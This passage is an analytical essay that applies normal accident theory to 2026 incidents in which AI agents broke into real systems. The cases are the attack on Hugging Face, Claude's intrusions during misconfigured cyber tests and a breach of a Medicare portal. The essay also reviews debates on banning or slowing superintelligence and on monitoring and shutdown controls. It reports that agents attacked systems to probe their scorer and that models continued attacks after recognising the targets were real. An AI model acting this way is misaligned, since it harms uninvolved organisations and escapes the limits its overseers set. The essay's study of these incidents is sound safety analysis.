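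The agents' mistaken belief about their test makes the case stronger, because an engineer would have found it very hard to predict an attack motivated by that belief. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI thought the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

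Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, draws a similar lesson in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). Hochstein argues that agents can pursue their goals in ways no human colleague would, and that better models will be harder to understand. The repairs of early July also fit Perrow's view that fixing one accident does not prevent the next. Staff blocked the routes they knew about, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

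But the failures did not combine purely by chance. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI could have looked for impossible tasks before the test, or given agents a safe way to stop. It now trains its models to report broken tasks.

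Staff also understood a good deal before the attack. On 27 June they correctly traced the alert to the agents and their message board, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The operators at Three Mile Island had only minutes to act, and their instruments were misleading. The attack moved too fast for people to review each step, but the warning period lasted more than six weeks, which is too long to count as tight coupling.

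OpenAI had tools that monitored agents' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident.

The intrusion is therefore best classed as a system accident that had also become a managerial failure by July. Under Perrow's 2012 definition, it would not count as a normal accident. It has much in common with the lost warnings from Davis-Besse.

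The reports do not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue. OpenAI was still reviewing its response when it published them. The technical report says that early signs "could" have led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes more, saying that they "should" have.

OpenAI paused some training, extended its monitoring, and set clearer rules about who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this would probably have stopped the test on 27 June.

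OpenAI also wants to build shutdown systems that need no human decision. Hochstein worries that agents trying to repair a failing system could make it worse and leave people to fix the result. Stopping a test is much simpler than repairing a network, so automatic shutdown carries less of this risk. But the monitoring also relies on AI models, so it could miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

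OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

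Anthropic ran the tests with Irregular, an outside company that supplies and helps run such exercises. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

In the most serious incident, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, it published a harmful software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to reach more of the company's infrastructure. The third incident involved a break-in to one company's online application.

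These were mainly component failure accidents. Claude's task was to break into other machines, and it had live internet access by mistake. Any engineer who knew about the connection would have expected the sequence of events that followed. Anthropic likewise called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test arrangements were more at fault than what Claude was trying to do.

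The software package fits this description less well. A fictional company's instructions, a public software library and a security firm's automatic scanner combined to harm a business that had no part in the test. Perrow described this kind of unplanned interaction, although this one still began with a single wrong connection.

Anthropic's description also gives too little weight to the models' own behaviour. All three models had received safety training, which should have provided some protection if the test environment failed. Six test runs led to the break-ins. In four of them, Claude eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real but continued the attack. In the run that published the package, Claude considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly decided it was not. It stopped only in the sixth, after recognising that the target was real, and by then it had already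 broken in. But a run in which the model stopped before breaking in would not be among these six, so safety training may work more often than it did here.

The incidents were managerial failures too. Anthropic admits that checking the connections beforehand, watching the tests as they ran, or reading the records more thoroughly could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely. Taking these ordinary precautions did not require anyone to foresee a strange combination of events. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and promised continuous monitoring and closer checks on suppliers. Its account leaves unclear how much of the misunderstanding was Irregular's fault. Anthropic approached the repairs as if it alone were responsible, and Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

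### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model obtained non-public statistics from a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI said the agent had been searching for answers during a test and had not seen personal health records.

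Emails tabled in November gave a more exact timeline. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August and that its email took nine more days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The government therefore heard about the breach 84 days after it happened, at least 29 days after OpenAI knew. The email also moved slowly within the government, which was a smaller failure of the same kind.

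Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said staff had seen it as "a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

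The delay was plainly a managerial failure, because neither complexity nor tight coupling prevented anyone from sending an email in August. Waiting for certainty also delayed Services Australia, which runs the portal, because it could not repair a weakness or check for other intruders until it knew about the first one.

The break-in is harder to classify because the published accounts contain little about its cause. Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated", which suggests an ordinary weakness, but a simple break-in can still result from a complicated chain of events at the company running the agent. The break-in happened about three weeks after an OpenAI team saw other agents reaching the internet without permission, and a wider check in late May might have prevented it.

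OpenAI now promises to notify those affected even before it fully understands an incident. It told the New South Wales government about a later breach within 48 hours. It is also reviewing tests back to November 2025, and by the time of the hearing it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. The Australian government set up a task force and began considering whether to make such reports compulsory, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

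| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From break-in to discovery by the AI company** | 9 days | Up to about three months | Up to eight weeks |
| **From discovery to telling the victim** | Same day | 3 days | At least 29 days |
| **Did the victim notice first?** | Yes | No, in the two cases where Anthropic reached the victim | No |
| **How the failures combined** | System accident | Mainly component failure | Unclear |
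| **Managerial failure** | Yes, by July | Yes, by both companies | Yes, in the delay |

### Did people get used to the warning signs?

The main alternative to Perrow's explanation is Diane Vaughan's account of the *Challenger* disaster, in which people gradually came to accept warning signs as normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and it can happen while everyone follows procedure and believes the system is safe.

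Barkett and colleagues fear the same drift at AI companies. They think it also helps explain Three Mile Island, where staff had become used to dealing informally with small faults. They call their reading "complementary" to Perrow's, and the two explanations can work together, as when the familiar pressurizer leak at Three Mile Island helped hide the stuck valve.

The Hugging Face case gives the theory some support. Researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI was also used to agents cheating on tests, which it describes as a long-standing problem throughout the field. When on-call staff saw agents misusing a message board in June, they may have treated it as a familiar kind of misbehaviour. Barkett and colleagues warn against this habit of fitting odd events into existing categories.

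But people can't get used to a warning they never received. At NASA, many of the same engineers and managers discussed damaged seals after one flight after another. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board in May and on-call staff saw it in June, but the leaders handling the outage in July did not know about it. The OpenAI case is closer to Hopkins' explanation of Three Mile Island as a failure to pass on information. Barkett and colleagues call this "structural secrecy" and treat it as one part of normalisation, but it can cause an accident even if nobody's standards have slipped.

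OpenAI's internal records could help distinguish the two explanations. If on-call staff had already closed several similar alerts without stopping a test, normalisation would be the better explanation. If the June alert was the first of its kind they had seen, poor communication and a bad decision would be enough to explain the incident.

The theory fits the other two incidents less closely. Anthropic did not know about the internet connection, so it had not chosen to accept it. The company may still have become overconfident, since it had run cybersecurity tests since February 2025 and, as it later observed, an exercise full of fictional targets can look low-risk. The Medicare delay came after OpenAI had recognised the breach, so it is better evidence of the company's sense of duty to outsiders than of its tolerance of danger.

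OpenAI's faster notice to New South Wales is a sign of learning by the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, because it followed new safety evidence. But it also followed a public scandal, so it does not show how the company would behave without public scrutiny.

### Who investigated, and what they could count

Much of this evidence comes from the companies whose conduct is in question. METR's investigation is the most independent part, but OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what its report notes. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The agents' records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the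 two models involved in the attack, and METR found that they made mistakes.

The investigation also did not cover the events of May or how OpenAI's staff responded to warnings. METR's findings therefore provide good evidence about the agents but little about the managers. The case for a managerial failure depends mostly on OpenAI's own admissions. Companies rarely invent embarrassing facts about themselves, so the admissions are believable, but they may be incomplete. Outside inquiries could fill some gaps, as the Australian emails did. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident.

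How often such accidents happen is also hard to tell. Anthropic's account is the most useful because it includes the tests in which nothing went wrong. Six of 141,006 runs involved break-ins, or about 1 in 23,500, which is low for a single run but high for a company that performs so many. At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic added that it had examined hundreds of millions of records and found no breaches like OpenAI's of Australian government websites.

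For the Hugging Face incident, METR gives only a rough total of tens of thousands of agents. If there were between 20,000 and 100,000, the 1,200 that used the message board made up 1 to 6 per cent of them. Because these agents influenced one another, their behaviour amounts to one large accident rather than 1,200 independent failures. No comparable total is available for the Medicare breach.

The three cases may also be unusual, since companies and journalists describe the most striking incidents in the most detail. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the underlying causes of the most serious ones, which would give researchers a better sample.

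The harm was far less than what Perrow would have called a catastrophe. The published accounts describe stolen data, misused computers and extensive repair work, but no deaths or injuries. The incidents show that AI agents can cross from a test into other people's systems and that companies can take weeks or months to notice, but they don't establish how likely agents are to cause a disaster.

As with Sagan's near-accidents, what stopped each incident matters. Hugging Face's defences contained the July attack, but it also wound down because many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. The public software library's security systems automatically removed Claude's harmful package. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' limited aims probably did much to reduce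 the damage, but companies can't rely on this as a safeguard, because those aims depended on the task the agents had been given.

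## Abandon, restrict or tolerate: the choice over advanced AI

By late 2026, each of Perrow's three policies had supporters in the debate over advanced AI. Some people wanted to abandon superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers that year, wanted to restrict how fast companies approach it. The American government and several academic writers preferred to tolerate AI while making it safer.

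### The case for never building it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the most thorough case for abandonment. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Developers train a model until it performs well, but they don't choose the aims it ends up with and can't read them.
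2. A system that succeeds at long, difficult tasks will pursue something persistently, and in new circumstances this will differ from what its developers wanted.
3. A superintelligence could get what it wanted without human help, and would use up resources that people need to live.
4. Developers would have to succeed at the first attempt, because nobody could correct a system that was able to resist correction.

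None of these steps depends on normal accident theory, because the disaster happens when the system works well at the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares use accidents mainly as comparisons. They discuss space probes, which engineers can rarely repair after launch, and Chernobyl, where the reaction grew faster than the operators could respond. These examples support the fourth step but provide little evidence about what goals a machine would have.

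The second and fourth steps need the most evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a goal nobody gave them, which fits the second step, but the goal was narrow and tied to their test. Critics of the fourth step argue that developers will build many intermediate systems first and can learn from those systems' failures. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system too weak to escape control is a poor guide to how a stronger one will behave when it can escape. Nobody can test that answer safely, and it justifies serious doubt about whether superintelligence can be made safe, though not the near certainty of the book's title.

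A ban doesn't require that certainty. A 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty under which nobody could own more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and they accept that countries might have to destroy an illegal data centre by force. Perrow never had to consider such measures, because a country could close its own reactors without attacking anyone else's.

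### A ban that could end

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 makes a milder demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. The Future of Life Institute, the American campaign group that organised the statement, says more than 71,000 people have signed it.

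Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power because he thought no amount of research would make it safe enough. People who sign the statement can believe that research will succeed. They are asking that developers bear the burden of proof, as in the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle.

The two kinds of ban may still have the same effect. If superintelligence would be complex and tightly coupled, no test could show that engineers had found every dangerous interaction, so a scientist who accepted Perrow's theory could never join a consensus that it was safe. But scientists can reach a consensus without proof, as biologists did on gene splicing after a few years of experiments, although some of them had feared serious harm. The statement does not say who would judge whether scientists agree, or what would count as public support.

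The organisers' reasons go well beyond accidents. The Future of Life Institute's announcement also listed unemployment, lost freedoms and dangers to national security. A perfectly reliable superintelligence could cause all three, so proving it safe and controllable would not answer every objection. The condition about public support partly addresses the objections that remain. Perrow would probably have approved of that condition, since he denied that experts had any special authority to decide which risks a society should run.

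The American politicians Sanders and Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence with no conditions for lifting it. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence and would create a federal agency to supervise the destruction of any that existed. Companies that broke the law could lose their right to exist, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the new agency had written its safety rules.

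The summary defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual, including any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that several existing models qualify. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a narrower test, which requires a system to surpass human abilities across most fields or be able to destroy or disempower humanity. A court would need to know exactly which systems the ban covered before it sent anyone to prison.

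The pause would be broader than the ban. According to The Standard, it would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that officials would adjust every year. By common estimates, training GPT-4 in 2022 took about twice that many operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Read literally, this rule would stop a company from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault, so the bill needs an exception for repairs.

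### Slowing down

Many people who build these systems want restriction instead. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A day later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The signatories asked for a way to slow down, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown.

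In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the work of building their successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a determined group of agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

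Amodei thought that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thought that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His view is close to Morone and Woodhouse's advice for technologies that don't suit trial and error.

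He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added five principles for an American law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises them:

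- Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators would work inside companies with nearly the same access as employees.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.
- A company would have to meet safety thresholds before making its models more capable.

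Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. According to the Italian report *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, in Punto Informatico, six METR researchers have worked with its new models since mid-October. After finding more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security.

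Its own waiting period is only 14 days, a gap that Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*. If a company produces a new generation of models every 120 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 12 per cent, compared with 50 to 75 per cent for a wait of 60 to 90 days. These increases would be smaller if the company could use the wait for other work on the next model.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomed many of the proposals but complained that they relied on Amodei's unexplained belief that Anthropic could build superintelligence safely. Amodei had promised to stop if he came to believe otherwise, and Mowshowitz asked why anyone should expect him to notice in time. The objection is fair, and Amodei could meet it by naming in advance the test results that would make Anthropic stop. Mowshowitz also reported that evaluators had received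 less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies wanted to protect trade secrets.

### What OpenAI stopped, and what it kept

OpenAI has stopped work more often than any other large AI company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. In September, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, after finding that an agent in training had reached a public chatbot.

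Also in September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was allowed to do. OpenAI kept the model and could still train a safer version, so the decision fits Perrow's policy of restriction rather than abandonment.

The decision shows that a safety test can stop a company from releasing a product. But the incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing models, and withholding a model from the public doesn't protect anyone from an agent that escapes during a test. The pauses didn't stop progress either. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") says OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing frontier models that autumn. Anthropic released two in November, the same month it announced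 its delay.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before they crossed each limit. Safety engineers call this a safety case, an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The limits could rise as safeguards improved.

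This plan reverses the usual order, in which a company builds a model and then looks for dangers. It also goes further than Amodei's view that careful choices can make the risks very small. Altman and Brockman accept that people might lose control of a superintelligence because they could no longer understand it, even if it shared their intentions.

The hard part is measuring how close a model is to a limit. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the n pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is:

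(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower figure means better prediction. The measure is attractive because it has tended to improve smoothly as models have grown. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from letting a model reason step by step. A company could therefore make a model much more dangerous without changing its perplexity. OpenAI published its own figures, but nobody outside the company can check them. OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

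### Treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these proposals rest on a mistaken view of AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society gradually. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people use it, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not change society suddenly.

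Their evidence is that people adopt new tools slowly. A study found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around them. Regulators can also impose limits where speed is dangerous. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply.

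Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should concentrate on resilience, much as Wildavsky recommended. That means learning more about how people use AI and preparing society to absorb mistakes and attacks. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies, for instance, would create single points of failure and leave everyone else less able to defend themselves.

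Narayanan and Kapoor cite a sepsis-warning program from the company Epic as a reason for caution in medicine, but the example also raises a doubt about how strong the natural brakes on adoption are. The program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. It had done well in Epic's tests partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outside researchers exposed the problem.

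Other critics object that the essay assumes away the systems that worry people most. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argued that people were already using chatbots for serious work without waiting for their institutions to approve. Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", reject the idea of a rapid takeoff, and describe what they consider the median outcome. An engineer who designed a sea wall for the median storm would build it far too low. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that walls cost money and that nobody can prepare for every imaginable storm. Those limits are a reason to compare costs, but they don't justify leaving out the worst case.

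The attack on Hugging Face is also awkward for them, because it came from agents in a test and did not depend on anyone adopting a product. Yet ordinary monitoring and clearer rules about stopping tests would probably have prevented it, which fits their view that people can control AI with familiar methods.

American policy is close to toleration with improvement. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out its four layers:

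1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from gaining access to other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

If OpenAI had already worked this way in June, the second layer might have caught the alert that on-call staff let pass. But the accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or standard testing method. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor, and nobody can make it stop if the audit goes badly.

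### Superintelligence on the policy chart

The horizontal axis of Perrow's policy chart measures how much harm a technology could do to people outside it. Superintelligence belongs at the far right if there is a credible path from building it to human extinction, because no other technology could do more harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would put it much further left, but only because they don't expect such a system to exist.

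Superintelligence's height on the chart depends on what people would lose by going without it. Nobody uses it yet, so refusing it would leave existing services untouched, whereas closing a reactor takes away electricity that people already use. Superintelligence resembles mirror bacteria in this respect, but its supporters expect far larger benefits.

Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A policy that delays AI by a few years could mean that people with fatal illnesses die before a cure is found.

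Opponents of superintelligence answer that narrower AI can supply most of these benefits. The best example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins and helped win a Nobel Prize in 2024. It can't make plans or act on its own. But AlphaFold learned from about fifty years of laboratory measurements. Many questions in medicine have no comparable data, and a system that could decide which experiments to run might answer them sooner.

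A general system below the level of superintelligence could also help choose those experiments. Drug trials would then take much of the remaining time, because researchers must wait to see whether patients improve. That wait would limit how quickly even a superintelligence could deliver treatments, so less would be lost by delaying it. Narrower AI therefore seems likely to supply a large share of the medical benefits, though nobody can say how large. The loss also depends on how lawmakers write the ban. Much less would be lost under a law that allowed today's best models than under the bill's pause, which would freeze them.

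### What a delay would cost

About 60 million people die each year. If, purely for illustration, superintelligence would prevent a third of those deaths and narrower AI would prevent none, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths, or 0.25 per cent of the eight billion people alive.

| Length of delay | Lives lost through delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
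| 1 year | 20 million | 0.25 percentage points |
| 10 years | 200 million | 2.5 percentage points |
| 50 years | 1 billion | 12.5 percentage points |

On these figures, a short delay is easy to justify. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if safety research in that time cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 9.7 per cent. A permanent ban is much harder to justify, because the losses it causes keep growing, while it can't remove more risk than there was at the start. By this calculation, a reversible ban is therefore better than an irreversible one, unless the danger is both large and impossible to reduce.

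The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less willing to wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will eventually die without a great advance in medicine. If superintelligence could prevent every death, each year of delay would need to cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. Even so, his models often favour a brief pause just before full deployment.

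Bostrom's argument counts only people who already exist. Anyone who also values future generations will accept a much longer delay in building superintelligence, because extinction would prevent all future lives, which a late cure would not. Bostrom also compares building superintelligence to having an operation, but his patient chooses the operation, while a company that builds superintelligence would choose for everyone.

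The poor may have the most to gain from faster growth and cheaper medicine, but those gains might not reach them. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, although a bed net costs only a few dollars. These children die more from a lack of money and working clinics than from a lack of scientific knowledge. A superintelligence might make clinics much cheaper to run, or its owners might keep most of the wealth it creates. A government that cited the poor as its reason for going ahead would need a plan for sharing the gains.

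### Who would gain power from a ban

A ban needs someone to enforce it, and an agency that could inspect every large data centre would have considerable power. Governments might also exempt their own military projects, which would be the worst outcome for anyone who fears tyranny. A freeze on training would help the companies that already have the best models, since new competitors could not catch up.

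Superintelligence could concentrate power much more. A company or government that controlled it might need far fewer soldiers, officials and workers, and so have less reason to care what they thought. Bernie Sanders thinks today's AI already gives a handful of companies far too much power, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. OpenAI replies that competition among companies limits such concentration and gives people more choice. This is reasonable while the competitors stay close, but AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into a large one.

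Banning everyone from having the most powerful systems is therefore probably less dangerous in this respect than licensing, which would reserve them for firms the government had approved. Exemptions would be dangerous, so a ban would have to cover governments' own projects and let outsiders check them.

### Whether rivals could agree to stop

Perrow's answer to concerns about Japanese competition was that a country can buy the products from its rival. That answer doesn't apply to superintelligence, because a disaster would not stay in the country that built the superintelligence, and no country would sell its rival a decisive military advantage.

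The race to build advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma, as many people describe it, only if the winner can expect to survive. In such a dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone stopped. OpenAI has complained of a milder version, saying that it lost ground because of its September pause and did not know whether other companies were taking similar precautions.

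Suppose a country values winning the race at 10, a shared halt at 6, a tied race at 3, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −100. The table shows the average result of each choice, first with no risk of catastrophe and then with a 10 per cent risk whenever anyone races.

| | Rival stops, no risk | Rival races, no risk | Rival stops, 10% risk | Rival races, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 6 | 0 | 6 | −10 |
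| **Race** | 10 | 3 | −1 | −7.3 |

The figures in this example are invented. With no risk of catastrophe, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Once the risk exceeds about 3.6 per cent, a country does better to stop if its rival has stopped. At 10 per cent, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does. Each country would gladly stop if it knew that the other had stopped too, so the problem becomes one of trust and inspection.

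This helps only if leaders believe in the risk. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's Global Times called Amodei's September plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of decisions about AI. The charge has some basis. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety, but he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A government that expects to lose a race is more likely to accept a halt, but less likely to trust one designed by the leading country.

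Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this objection applies only to America stopping alone, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. He also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow some delay. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could build some of the trust that a larger agreement would need.

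### How inspectors could check

Inspectors could look for the specialised chips used to train frontier models. Training one takes many thousands of these chips, which only a few factories can make, and a great deal of electricity. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Developers would keep a record of each training run, which inspectors could compare with the saved copies. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could assemble a secret supply.

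The system would detect the largest projects much more reliably than smaller ones. A leading AI chip of 2023 can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Ten thousand of these chips would reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, and 1,000 would reach it in about nine and a half months. A thousand chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse and use about 1.4 megawatts.

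Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a project that had needed 10,000 chips would need about 160. Inspections that applied only above a fixed number of chips would soon miss dangerous projects, and lowering the threshold to catch them would bring in more and more ordinary businesses. A ban could slow this improvement by restricting research, but inspectors couldn't detect when someone had thought of a better method.

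Checking compliance would therefore work best in the first years of a ban, which suits a temporary halt better than a permanent one. Checks would also work better against companies than against governments willing to hide chips underground, though even a government would have to trust hundreds of engineers not to talk.

Amodei's embedded evaluators can check what a company does with the computers it is known to have. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could tell a rival company whether a promised pause was real if they could see everything relevant and publish their findings.

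### What the public and researchers want

Polls show strong support for caution, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz reports a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64 per cent of American adults agreed with the institute's position on superintelligence and 5 per cent supported the status quo. The 64 per cent combined people who thought companies should never develop superhuman AI with people who thought they should wait until it was proved safe and controllable. The poll described the status quo as fast, unregulated development, which few people would endorse for any technology.

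Gallup offered a more balanced choice in 2025. It asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. That is evidence of public support for restriction, but it doesn't show that people want a ban. Neither poll told people about the possible downsides of a delay.

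AI researchers are more divided. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 and asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Yet the median respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

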